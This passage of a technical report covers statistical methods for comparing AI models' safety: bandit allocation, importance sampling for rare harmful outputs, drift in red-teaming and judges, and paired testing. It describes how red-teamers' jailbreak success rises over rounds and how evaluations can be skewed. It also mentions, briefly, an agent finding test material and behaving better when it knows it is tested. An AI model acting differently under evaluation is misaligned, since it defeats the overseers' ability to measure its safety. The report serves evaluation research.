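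*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) presents another method that weighs the value of each result against its cost. It searches for the best combination of language model, prompt and settings. A Gittins index is the guaranteed score that an evaluator would accept instead of continuing to pay for tests of one combination. The method tests the combination with the highest index, and also uses the indices to decide when another query is no longer worth its price. On recorded results from three sets of test questions, covering school mathematics, physical common sense and academic subjects, it usually found better combinations for the same money than UCB-E, an established best-arm method.

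Unlike DBCARE, the Gittins method allows a different price for each query, including the cost of human grading. It also depends on a prior, a statement of which scores were plausible before testing, whereas Harding and Kandasamy's results hold for the worst case. Neither method limits the chance of a wrong verdict to a chosen delta. This may not matter to a developer picking between two similar candidates, but it is a serious drawback for a public claim that one model is safer. When the models are close, both methods may name one on little more than a guess, so the developer can't say that testing showed it to be safer.

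### Rare failures

Some of the most serious failures happen once in thousands of runs or less often. With delta at 5%, it takes at least about 265 runs to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%, but about 31,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%, even though one model still fails twice as often as the other. At the lower rates, each run supplies only 0.0000852 units of evidence with the best split, and the 2.65 units required divided by 0.0000852 is about 31,000. Track-and-stop with the proved threshold would use about 186,000 runs. The 31,000-run minimum would cost about $1,240 before grading at four cents a prompt, or $3.1 million at $100 per agentic run.

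A test with no failures can be misleading at these rates. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, and one that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance.

If the evaluator weights failures by severity, rare ones take up most of the budget. Suppose one kind of failure occurs in 10% of runs and another in 0.1%, but the second does 100 times as much harm. Both contribute equally to expected harm, but after weighting, the standard deviation of the rare kind is about ten times as large, so the square-root rule gives it about ten times as many runs at the same price. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) reaches a similar result for finding the best arm. As events become rarer, the arm with the rarest events gets nearly all the runs, and the best arm's share relative to it shrinks with the square root of the ratio between their frequencies.

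Averages may also be the wrong measure when a few runs cause most of the harm. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* adapts track-and-stop to two measures from finance. Value at risk is a loss that only a stated share of outcomes exceeds, and conditional value at risk is the average loss within that worst share. These measures suit results such as how much money an agent loses in each run. They add nothing for yes/no results. If a model fails in fewer than 5% of runs, the average over its worst 5% is 20 times its failure rate, so the ranking stays the same. The method also requires the evaluator to state beforehand how extreme the losses can be, which is hard for a new kind of accident.

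Two studies from 2026 attack the number of runs directly, using importance sampling. The evaluator draws replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the real model and 1 in 10 under the altered one, each time it appears it counts as 0.001 of a failure. Averaged over k replies, the estimate is

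(1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the reply's probabilities under the real and the altered model.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered version by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. They mix it with the original model, or switch back to the original partway through a reply, to keep the corrections from becoming too large. Their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needed. At that rate, 500 replies from plain sampling would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

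Their data also show that small samples can miss many failures. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. When they took only each model's most predictable reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 random replies per question, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Llama looked safer with few replies per question, but Qwen looked safer after about 1,000. Even harmless rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about a model's overall failure rate.

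The probabilities of much rarer events can be estimated in small models. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the event more often while keeping the copy close to the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the presence of particular words, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

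That efficiency doesn't yet allow fine comparisons. With 128 samples per estimate and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates from the smaller model fell within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value on average. An evaluator could distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but couldn't tell which of two models fails twice as often. The altered model may also miss one of the ways the original can fail. The estimate then looks stable but is too low, and if this happens with only one of the two models, the comparison favours that model.

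Both methods need access to the model's internals and to the probability of each word it produces. A developer has that access, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts usually doesn't. Yang and colleagues also mention an approach by Jones and colleagues that extrapolates from smaller numbers of queries to the risk at full-release scale. It needs fewer runs but relies on the trend continuing beyond the data.

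Importance sampling also gives track-and-stop weighted numbers instead of yes/no results, and one unlikely reply can carry an enormous weight. The threshold proved for yes/no results therefore no longer applies. For now, the safest way to use importance sampling is to estimate each model's rare failures separately, with an interval from many repetitions, and report the estimates next to the main comparison.

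### Scores with the wrong distribution

Adaptive testing works well on graded scores only if the evaluator's statistical model fits them. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts in a test have a pass rate above a chosen level. They treat each prompt as an arm. After every reply, they update their estimate of the system's pass rate on that prompt, then choose the next prompt that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

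With yes/no results, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer replies than equal division on two agentic tests. On a set of 100 harmful requests, it needed no fewer replies when the level was a 95% refusal rate. The model refused nearly all of those requests almost every time, so no group of prompts needed more replies than the rest. This is likely to be common in safety evaluations, since well-trained models refuse most harmful requests. At levels of 80% or lower, the method needed 54% to 84% fewer replies on the same requests.

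The researchers also simulated a comparison of two systems on 50 prompts, only ten of which separated them. With an average of half a reply per prompt from each system, equal division picked the better system in 73.5% of runs. Choosing prompts jointly for both systems raised this to 84.1%, and choosing them separately for each system raised it to 91.8%. But separate choices almost always gave the two systems different numbers of replies on some prompts, so part of the measured difference could come from the allocation. The error rates of the joint and separate methods, about 16% and 8%, are also well above a delta of 5%.

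For graded scores, Kher and colleagues used two AI judges that rated 100 replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5. A judge's rating of the same reply could vary between calls, and they wanted to count the replies that a judge would rate 5 more than 75% of the time. Their first statistical model gave each of the five scores its own probability. Under this model, adaptive sampling needed 81% to 88% less budget to match the final accuracy of equal division, and its 90% intervals contained the true count in 98% to 100% of runs.

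The second model assumed that each reply's ratings cluster around one level of quality. This was wrong for one judge, Gemma-4-31B, which gave some replies mostly very high or very low scores, with few in between. Coverage of the 90% intervals fell to between 13% and 23%. Adaptive sampling made the problem worse because it concentrated on those uncertain replies, so the model's intervals narrowed around a wrong answer sooner. The researchers knew the true counts because they simulated the judge calls from the judges' own score probabilities.

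The same thing can happen in track-and-stop, because the likelihood-ratio statistic measures evidence under an assumed distribution. Human experts can split as Gemma did, and the chemists who rated Fable 5.1's help with weapons are an example. If half the ratings on a 0-to-4 scale are 0 and half are 4, the standard deviation is 2. An evaluator who assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 will overstate the evidence by a factor of four and stop far too early.

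A simple way to avoid assuming the wrong distribution for the grades is to turn them into yes/no results before testing, for example by counting any rating of 2 or more as a failure. The failure rate then determines the distribution of a single result, so no assumption about its shape is needed. This loses some information, because a 2 and a 4 now count the same, and the evaluator must set the cut-off before seeing any ratings.

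## When failure rates change during the evaluation

Track-and-stop's limit on wrong verdicts assumes constant failure rates, a condition called *stationarity*. An evaluation can take weeks, during which the attackers, the models, the judges and the test questions can all change. The procedure can then name one of two equally safe models as safer, however small delta is.

### Four causes of change

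Red-teamers improve with practice. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed automated attackers over 24 rounds. In rounds 2 to 12, attacks that most resembled a success from the previous round worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks. The advantage was just as large when the defending model never changed, so attackers can benefit from experience alone. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 people refined their attacks between attempts and succeeded 36.2% of the time against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against a hardened version. However, they made more attempts per task against the hardened version. Better tools can have a larger effect than practice. The red-teaming system in *ASTRA* (2025) succeeded against one team's model 22% of the time in one tournament and, after a redesign, over 90% of the time in the next.

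Developers also change models and safeguards without changing the name. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety classifier that screens requests and blocks one reported attack in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a run labelled "Fable 5" may test a different model. In March and April 2026, three changes to the coding product Claude Code affected different models on different dates. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an instruction to be brief, which was one of these changes, lowered two models' scores by 3% on one evaluation. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through the API, the interface for other programs.

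Some changes are accidents. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report that a faulty software rollout degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers for changes every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 services, and none in OpenAI's 19. The average was 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, a month-long comparison of two models would have about a 13% chance of including at least one change.

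An automatic judge can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced one version of the model Mistral Small with the next and kept the instructions the same. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-rated group changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the judge model but made its instructions stricter, to imitate a silent change in scoring policy. Even if the judge stays fixed, its agreement with human graders may fall because the kinds of cases it grades change (*PromptOps*, 2026).

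Finally, test items can leak. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that come across the name of the test, the question or the answer while searching the web. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that this can inflate scores on tests that were originally clean. In a safety evaluation, an agent might find out that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

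Each cause can affect both models equally or change the gap between them.

| Cause | Affects both models equally | Changes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers learn | They find a trick that works on both models | They practise more on one model, or find a trick that works only on it |
| A system changes | An update to shared test software affects both | One developer adds a safeguard |
| The judge changes | It becomes stricter about every reply | It becomes stricter about a style that one model uses more |
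| Test items leak | Both models can find them online | Only one model can search the web or trained on the items |

The distinction is rarely exact. If a new trick doubles both failure rates, from 10% and 20% to 20% and 40%, the gap between them also doubles, from 10 to 20 percentage points, but the same model remains safer.

### How a common change becomes a false difference

Suppose two models each fail 20% of the time, and halfway through the test the red-teamers find a trick that raises both failure rates to 40%. 80% of Model A's runs take place before the discovery, compared with 20% of Model B's.

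| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs while the rate is 20% | 504 | 126 |
| Runs while the rate is 40% | 126 | 504 |
| Expected failures | 151 | 227 |
| Apparent failure rate | 24% | 36% |

After about 630 runs of each model, the likelihood-ratio statistic reaches 10.8 and passes the two-arm threshold for a delta of 5%. The evaluator then wrongly announces that A is safer. A stricter delta of 0.1% would only delay this mistake to about 875 runs of each model.

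The false gap equals the size of the change times the difference between the two models' shares of runs done before the change. Here that is 60% of 20 points, or 12 points. The gap disappears if those shares are equal. More runs don't remove it if the imbalance continues.

With one evaluation and equal prices, track-and-stop divides the runs almost equally throughout, so it would rarely produce such an uneven schedule. A laboratory could easily end up with one if it got access to one model a week before the other. Track-and-stop can also cause an imbalance when its estimate of the best split changes. In the earlier example of D-tracking, the first arm had 70 of the first 100 runs, and the second arm then got the next 40 to catch up. If both failure rates had risen from 20% to 40% at run 100, the observed failure rate would be 20% for the first arm and 31% for the second.

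### The Shifting Means model

Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means*, study common changes of this kind. Their examples come from websites, where sales of every product may fall after a holiday. In round t, the average reward of arm a is

Bₜ − Δₐ.

Δₐ is the constant amount by which arm a falls short of the best arm. Bₜ is a shift that the experimenter never sees and that affects every arm equally. It may change in every round and may depend on all earlier results. In a safety test, a safe result can count as 1 and an unsafe one as 0.

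The model also assumes that the average rewards stay between −U and U, for a known U, and that the random noise around them has a known limit, σ², which takes the place of the variance.

If the sampling rule is deterministic, someone who knows it and the past results can predict which model will be tested next. An opponent can then shift the failure rates to hide the difference between the models. Suppose A normally fails 20% of the time and B 30%. If the opponent adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate whenever A is tested, both models fail 30% of the time, and no amount of testing shows that A is safer. The same thing can happen without an opponent if a laboratory always tests A in the morning, when its red-teamers are fresh, and B in the afternoon.

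If the likelihood-ratio statistic ignores the shifts, it can end the evaluation too easily, because random shifts add variance that it leaves out. In a simple test by Zierahn and colleagues on normally distributed results, shifts that double the variance raise the chance of a wrong conclusion from δ to about √δ, for example from 5% to 22%.

Yes/no results don't have that problem. If the failure rate varies independently from run to run, each result is still a yes/no draw with the same overall failure probability, so the ordinary variance formula holds. The danger for failure rates is changes that last for many runs, as in the 630-run example.

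If the test allows for a separate shift in every run, its statistic stays at zero and it never stops. Each run tests only one model, so for any result, some shift makes that result equally probable whether A or B is safer.

### Random choices and weighted results

Zierahn and colleagues' solution, Importance Weighting for Shifting Means (ISM), chooses each arm at random with known probabilities, then divides each result by the probability of choosing the arm that produced it. A result from an arm with an 80% chance of being chosen counts 1.25 times, and one from an arm with a 20% chance counts five times.

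This weighting corrects the false difference above. Suppose the schedule came from choosing A at random, with a probability of 80% before the change and 20% after it. A's expected weighted failures are 101 × 1.25 before the change and 50 × 5 after it, which total 378 when calculated from unrounded counts. B's are 25 × 5 and 202 × 1.25, which also total 378. Dividing each total by the 1,260 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 30% for both models. The choices must be random because a fixed schedule with the same proportions would let conditions vary with the choice of arm.

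To decide when to stop, ISM adds up evidence that A is safer than B. A run of A adds (λX − α)/w and a run of B adds (−λX − β)/w, where X is the result, w is the probability of choosing the arm that was run, and λ sets how strongly each result counts. The deductions α and β are large enough that, if B were at least as safe as A, the earlier fair-game argument would still apply however the failure rates shifted. The evaluator can therefore stop when the evidence that one arm is safer than each rival exceeds log((K − 1)/δ), where K is the number of arms. For two models and a δ of 5%, this threshold is 3.0 and doesn't rise with the number of runs.

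Before each run, ISM uses its current estimates of the gaps to set the probabilities and the three numbers. It also mixes in a small chance of choosing any arm, which shrinks as 1/√t. As with track-and-stop, bad estimates don't affect the limit on wrong verdicts. The limit holds even when the gaps vary, provided the same model is always the safer one.

For K arms, the average number of runs at small delta is of order

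K(σ² + U²)/gap² × log(1/δ).

With two arms, the upper limit is 8(σ² + U²)/gap² per unit of log(1/δ), compared with the 8σ²/gap² needed for bell-curve results without shifts. For yes/no results, σ² is at most 1/4 and U is 1, which makes the limit five times the amount needed without shifts. Subtracting 0.5 from every result reduces U to 0.5 and the limit to twice that amount.

Zierahn and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. They draw random shifts from a bounded distribution that makes the gaps especially hard to detect, and show that these shifts act like extra noise with a variance of nearly U²/π². The resulting lower bound has the same form as the cost of ISM. When the gaps are small compared with U, the two differ by a factor of at most about 20, and the factor approaches 2 when ordinary noise dominates. Without a limit on the average rewards, the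 number of runs would also be unlimited.

The experiments used four arms with the same gaps as one of Garivier and Kaufmann's problems. The table shows the average number of runs over 1,000 simulated tests.

| Delta | Predicted for very small delta | Simulated average (95% interval) | Excess over prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 11,434 | 28,085 to 29,470 | 146% to 158% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 114,340 | 140,868 to 143,920 | 23% to 26% |
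| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,143,403 | 1,199,222 to 1,207,930 | 5% to 6% |

At a delta of 10%, track-and-stop had needed about 4,000 runs on the problem without shifts, so ISM needed about seven times as many. The simulated shifts were independent from run to run and the results were yes/no, which is the harmless case described above. Ordinary track-and-stop would have kept its guarantee there, so this experiment didn't need the protection that ISM's extra runs provided. In other simulations, the researchers gave ISM wrong values of U. It still found the best arm every time, except in 4 of 1,000 tests with U set to 1/4.

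The method requires the evaluator to know U and σ² in advance, its cost formula is proved only for very small delta, and all the experiments used artificial data. It also assumes that the gap between the two models' failure rates stays constant, which is doubtful because a new attack is more likely to multiply both rates by the same factor than to add the same number of percentage points to each.

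### Other methods for changing conditions

Methods given more information about the changes can partly avoid this problem. Russac and colleagues' method, described earlier, treats times of day as subpopulations with known frequencies. Zierahn and colleagues cite work by Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh on common shifts with a fixed budget, in which the experimenter learns when each change happens. *Almost Minimax Optimal Best Arm Identification in Piecewise Stationary Linear Bandits* (2024) covers conditions that stay constant for a while and then jump, so the method has to estimate both the rewards and when the jumps happen.

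*Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022) adapts Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is best given the results so far. The adapted version records the conditions of every run, such as the day of the week, and estimates how each arm would do over the whole mix of conditions. In a simulated week with 100 users a day, ordinary Thompson sampling did badly because it treated differences between days as differences between arms.

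Testing the options in turn also led to a nearly optimal choice. The new method's main advantage was that fewer users got a bad option during the experiment. This matters little in a sealed safety test, so an evaluator could test the models in turn instead.

### Red-teamers who learn

In the Shifting Means model, failure rates change regardless of which arm the evaluator runs. But when red-teamers learn, an AI model's failure rate can depend on how many sessions they have already spent on it, so testing it more can make it look less safe.

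Suppose two equally safe models each have a failure rate of 40% − 20% × e^(−n/100) in their nth session, so the rate starts near 20% and approaches 40% as red-teamers learn. If a session costs nine times as much on B as on A, the square-root rule gives A three times as many sessions. After 300 sessions on A and 100 on B, the average failure rate is about 34% for A and 27% for B. Randomising the order wouldn't remove this difference. It shrinks once the red-teamers have little left to learn, but human red-teaming budgets often run out well before then.

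The bandit literature calls arms that improve with each pull *rising bandits*. In *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023) had in mind software that gets better at a task with more computing time. They assume that each pull improves an arm by no more than the previous pull did. They define the best arm as the one with the highest expected reward after T pulls, where T is the whole budget. If a successful attack counts as a reward, the "best" arm is the less safe model.

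The answer can depend on T. Suppose that after n sessions on each model, Model A's failure rate is 30% − 20% × e^(−n/50) and Model B's is 25% − 5% × e^(−n/50). At first, A fails about 10% of the time and B about 20%, but after about 55 sessions on each, B becomes the safer model. A is therefore safer against a beginner and B against an expert, so the evaluator must specify how experienced the attacker is to determine which model is safer.

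Averages react more slowly, so in this example A's average failure rate doesn't overtake B's until about session 141. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) defines the best arm by its average over the whole budget and calculates how many pulls that arm needs before its average is the highest.

Mussi and colleagues estimate the final reward in two ways. The cautious estimate averages only the most recent results, assuming no further improvement. The optimistic estimate extends the recent trend in a straight line to the end of the budget. One of their two algorithms, R-UCBE, repeatedly pulls the arm whose optimistic estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. Estimating a trend takes more data than estimating an average, and they proved that no method can be reliable unless the budget is large enough. Their assumption that improvements diminish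 also excludes a late breakthrough, such as the discovery of a universal jailbreak in the last week.

A simpler option is to give both models the same number of sessions and compare them at equal experience. In the earlier example with runs at $9 and $1, this costs about 25% more than the best split. Red-teamers may also learn tricks that work on both models, so the evaluator should still randomise which model they attack first.

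### Testing in pairs

For one evaluation, the cheapest protection against changes that affect both models is to test them in pairs, running one soon after the other in an order decided by a coin toss. The evaluator counts only the pairs in which exactly one model failed. If the models are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that failed, whether the failure rate at that moment is 20% or 40%. McNemar's test uses the same idea. The random order also protects against changes between the two runs of a pair, unless those changes depend on which model went first.

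This costs almost nothing in lost information. If the models fail 30% and 20% of the time, exactly one fails in 38% of pairs, and in 63% of those it is the less safe model. A pair supplies less than 1% less evidence than two ordinary runs. The stopping rule is also cheaper, because the only unknown quantity is how often each model is the one that failed. By the earlier argument about averaged failure rates, the evaluator can stop after m such pairs when the evidence exceeds

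log(2√m/δ).

With delta at 5%, the test needs about 950 runs on average, compared with about 1,660 for the two-arm rule with equal numbers of runs. The limit on wrong verdicts holds when conditions change, as long as the less safe model never becomes the safer one. But pairing gives up the savings from running the cheaper model more often.

For a weighted risk score, the identical batches described earlier serve the same purpose. Each batch includes both models, so a shared change cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The order within each batch should be random. The variance may still change with the failure rate, from 0.16 at 20% to 0.24 at 40%. Assuming the maximum variance of 0.25 throughout is safe and makes the error limit exact, but raises the cost by 56% if the failure rates stay at 20%.

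Pairs and batches require access to both models for the whole test. If one developer provides access in May and the other in June, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference in failure rates comes from the models or from the month of testing.

### Reference runs and frozen versions

Pairing protects the comparison but doesn't show what changed. To find out, the evaluator can keep testing a third model whose files never change, such as an open-weight model run on the laboratory's own computers. If the third model's failure rate rises, the attackers, the judge or the test software must have changed. If the failure rate changes for only one of the two models being compared, the cause is probably in that model.

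Reference runs are an affordable way to detect only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, the evaluator needs about 80 reference runs before the change and 80 after it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 before and 1,090 after. If the reference model costs as much to test as each of the other two and is run alongside every pair, it raises the total cost by half.

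Checking the judge is cheaper, because the evaluator can save a set of replies and have the judge regrade them every day. Since the replies stay the same, any lasting shift in the grades must come from the judge. If the judge changes, the evaluator can use one fixed version of it to regrade every saved reply from both models. The evaluator should then recalculate the evidence and continue testing if the evidence no longer passes the threshold.

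The evaluator should also ask both developers for fixed versions of their models, including safeguards and system instructions, and check that they stay fixed. Chauvin and colleagues check for changes by sending the letter "x" and recording the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. A change in the average probabilities suggests that something in the system has changed. The method can detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's price. It works only if the service returns these probabilities, as 23% of the services they reached through the marketplace OpenRouter did. It also can't show whether a change affects safety.

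Freezing a public model during a test makes it less safe, because known weaknesses go unrepaired until the test ends. A developer can avoid this by giving the evaluator a separate frozen copy and repairing the public model immediately. The verdict then applies to the copy, and the repaired model needs a new test.

### When the gap itself moves

If the less safe model becomes the safer one during the test, no sampling rule can give a lasting answer. Suppose Model A always fails 20% of the time, and Model B fails 30% of the time until an update reduces its rate to 10%. If the update comes three-quarters of the way through, B's failure rate averages 25% over the test, so A is safer on average even though B is safer when the result is announced.

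The evaluator can compare the models as they are on a stated date. Results from before the last important change then no longer count, which could waste most of the budget. Alternatively, the evaluator can compare averages over a stated period, as Qin and Russo do. They argue that an option that did better for a couple of weeks will probably keep doing better. That is reasonable for daily or weekly variation, but not after one developer has repaired a weakness.

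*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the arm with the best average over a fixed period when every arm may change at any time. For ordinary arms, choosing at random with equal probabilities is as good as any method, up to constant factors in the rate at which errors become less likely. Adapting to early results can't help much in the worst case, because they may have nothing to do with later ones. The evaluator also can't safely stop early, because a model that leads after two weeks may have the worse average after four. Track-and-stop therefore loses the savings it gets from stopping early.

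A published verdict should therefore give the dates of testing, the exact versions and the attackers' level of experience. A comparison that used Fable 5 on 11 June 2026 would have tested a system without the new classifier. When Fable 5 returned under the same name on 1 July, the reported attack almost never worked.

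## When runs are not independent of one another

Track-and-stop also assumes that runs are independent, meaning that once the evaluator knows the failure rates, one run's result carries no information about another's. If both models attempt the same tasks, their results tend to rise and fall together, and an evaluator who accounts for this can save money by comparing the models with fewer runs. But if many runs of the same model share a red-teamer or a scenario, they contain less evidence than the likelihood-ratio statistic indicates, and the evaluator may name the wrong model far more often than delta allows.

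### Giving both models the same tasks

Some tasks are harder to handle safely than others. Suppose two models never fail on the easier half of a set of prompts, and each fails 40% of the time on the harder half. Each model then has an overall failure rate of 20%. If the evaluator draws a separate prompt for each model, both fail 4% of the time. If both get the same prompt, both fail 8% of the time, and the correlation between their failures is 0.25.

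Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, describe such results with a formula for human ratings of AI output, in which a score is the sum of the model's quality, the item's difficulty and noise. When both models get the same item, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. The correlation between the two scores equals difficulty's share of the total variance. If that share is half, the correlation is 0.5, and the difference has half the variance it would have if the models got different items. The formula is only approximate for yes/no results.

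Testing the models in pairs, as recommended in the previous section, cancels out changes that affect both. Giving both models in a pair the same task also makes the comparison more precise. The table shows the effect for models that fail 30% and 20% of the time, with delta at 5%.

| | Different tasks | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which exactly one model fails | 38% | 20% |
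| Share of those in which the less safe model fails | 63% | 75% |
| Least average number of runs | 400 | 200 |
| Average number with the stopping rule for pairs | 950 | 420 |

When both models run the same tasks, fewer pairs of runs give different results, but each pair that does is stronger evidence. At $10 a run, the lowest possible average cost falls from $4,000 to $2,000.

The first table of bills gave $4,000 as the minimum for any procedure. That minimum still holds when the evaluator buys one independent result at a time, but running both models on the same task is a different experiment. Paired results show how often both models fail together, which can't be worked out from their separate failure rates. If the evaluator treats each pair as a single run with its own price, the same argument gives a new minimum, in this case 200 runs.

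### When pairing beats the square-root rule

Pairing forces the evaluator to run both models equally often, while the square-root rule would buy more runs of the cheaper one. Let the models' prices be cA and cB, let both have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between their results on the same task. With n pairs, the estimated gap has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n and the bill is n(cA + cB). Multiplying the two gives the price of precision:

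pairs: 2σ²(1 − ρ)(cA + cB)

separate tasks with the square-root rule: σ²(√cA + √cB)²

Pairing is cheaper when

ρ > 1 − (√cA + √cB)² / (2(cA + cB)).

| Ratio of prices | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.21 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.40 |

The right-hand side is also the fraction of the total cost that the square-root rule saves compared with equal numbers of runs. That fraction is never more than half, so pairing is cheaper at any prices if the correlation is above 0.5. If the prices are equal, any positive correlation is enough.

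A pilot of 50 pairs measures a low correlation only to within about 0.14 either way, so it often can't settle whether to pair. But choosing the wrong method near the break-even point adds little expense. At a price ratio of 10 to 1, pairing costs 27% more than the square-root rule if the results are uncorrelated, and 36% less if the correlation is 0.5. Since pairing also protects against changing conditions, it is a sensible default unless the prices differ greatly.

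The correlation can't be high when one model is much less safe than the other. For failure rates of 10% and 1%, it can't exceed 0.30 even if the safer model fails only on tasks where the other one also fails. Detecting a gap that wide takes few runs anyway.

The evaluator can also combine the two approaches by running the expensive model on some tasks and the cheap model on those tasks and many more. The cheap model's extra results show whether the shared tasks were unusually hard, and the evaluator can correct the expensive model's failure rate accordingly. With the best correction, the price of precision is

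σ²(√((1 − ρ²)cA) + (1 − ρ)√cB)²,

where A is the expensive model and the formula calls for more runs of B. At 10 to 1 and a correlation of 0.21, where pairing and the square-root rule cost the same, this design costs 13% less than either.

For a weighted risk score, each evaluation's pair of runs becomes a single arm whose price is the sum of the two models' prices. In the earlier example with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 on every evaluation would cut the minimum cost from $20,600 to about $10,700. That correlation is plausible for prompts and agentic tasks but less so for red-teaming, where using the same attack on both models can be unfair to the one it was developed on. If the correlation in red-teaming were only 0.1, the minimum cost would be about $17,100, because red-teaming accounts for most of the spending.

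An evaluator who gives both models the same tasks but uses the ordinary two-arm statistic usually wastes money without raising the error rate. The statistic is calculated as if the difference were noisier than it is, so testing continues longer than necessary.

### Using results from other models and questions

Several methods for choosing among many AI models make fuller use of similarity. They treat the results as a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and try to avoid filling in every cell.

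Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, started from UCB-E, a bandit method for a fixed budget. At each step it picks the model with the highest value of

average score so far + √(a/n),

where n is the number of questions the model has answered and a controls how much the method explores. The model then answers a random new question. Weak models soon fall behind and get no more questions. UCB-E treats every model separately, so they added a version that predicts the empty cells. It assumes that a few hidden features of each model and each question explain most of the table, which statisticians call a low-rank factorisation. By fitting many such factorisations to slightly different parts of the data, the method estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The chosen model then answers the question with the most uncertain prediction.

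In tests with 103 to 205 models, prompts or settings, the two methods found the best option with 5% to 15% of the usual number of evaluations. The version with predictions did better than plain UCB-E when the top options were close, but worse when one option was well ahead.

When only two models are compared, a much smaller share of the table can be inferred from the rest. In the simplest case, where a single feature explains the whole table exactly, the number of cells needed is the number of models plus the number of questions, minus one. With 1,000 questions, that is 1,149 of 150,000 cells for 150 models, but 1,001 of 2,000 for two models.

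Predictions can also be wrong. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) corrects for this with a method called PULSE, which adds a correction to the predicted average score based on how far off the predictions were on randomly chosen questions. The resulting estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are. With the best weight on the predictions, its variance is at most 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from observed scores alone, where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and true scores. If the predictions are useless, the method lowers their weight towards zero.

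The tests of PULSE used recorded results for about 4,400 models and 21,500 questions. The older half of the models supplied the features of each question. The newer half supplied sets of 1,000 models in which the top two differed by about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points, and each experiment was repeated 500 times. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. A version that used the predictions without any correction did worse throughout than every other method tested, including those that used no predictions.

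PULSE suits two-model comparisons better than the earlier methods because it uses older models' results to learn about the questions. A laboratory that keeps its results for every prompt could do the same with safety tests. It would save less if a new model failed in ways that its predecessors didn't, but the correction would still keep the estimate unbiased.

Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, use the similarity between models without predicting anything. Their method, Synchronized Successive Rejects, tests the models in phases and drops the weakest as it goes. It gives all the models the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out. The proven limit on its error is lower when the models are more alike. On 15 standard benchmarks, it had the lowest average error rate of the methods tested, and the paper reports a possible threefold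 saving. With two models there is only one to reject, so the method amounts to a fixed-size paired test.

None of these methods replaces track-and-stop's stopping rule. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* points out that they generally work with a budget set in advance. The 95% in the PULSE experiments is a success rate measured in simulations where the right answer was known, and an evaluator comparing two new models has no known answer to check against.

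### Many attempts by few red-teamers

Red-teamers differ in skill, and each tends to reuse favourite tricks. Two attempts by the same person are therefore more alike than two attempts by different people. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between attempts by the same person is ρ, the variance of the average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

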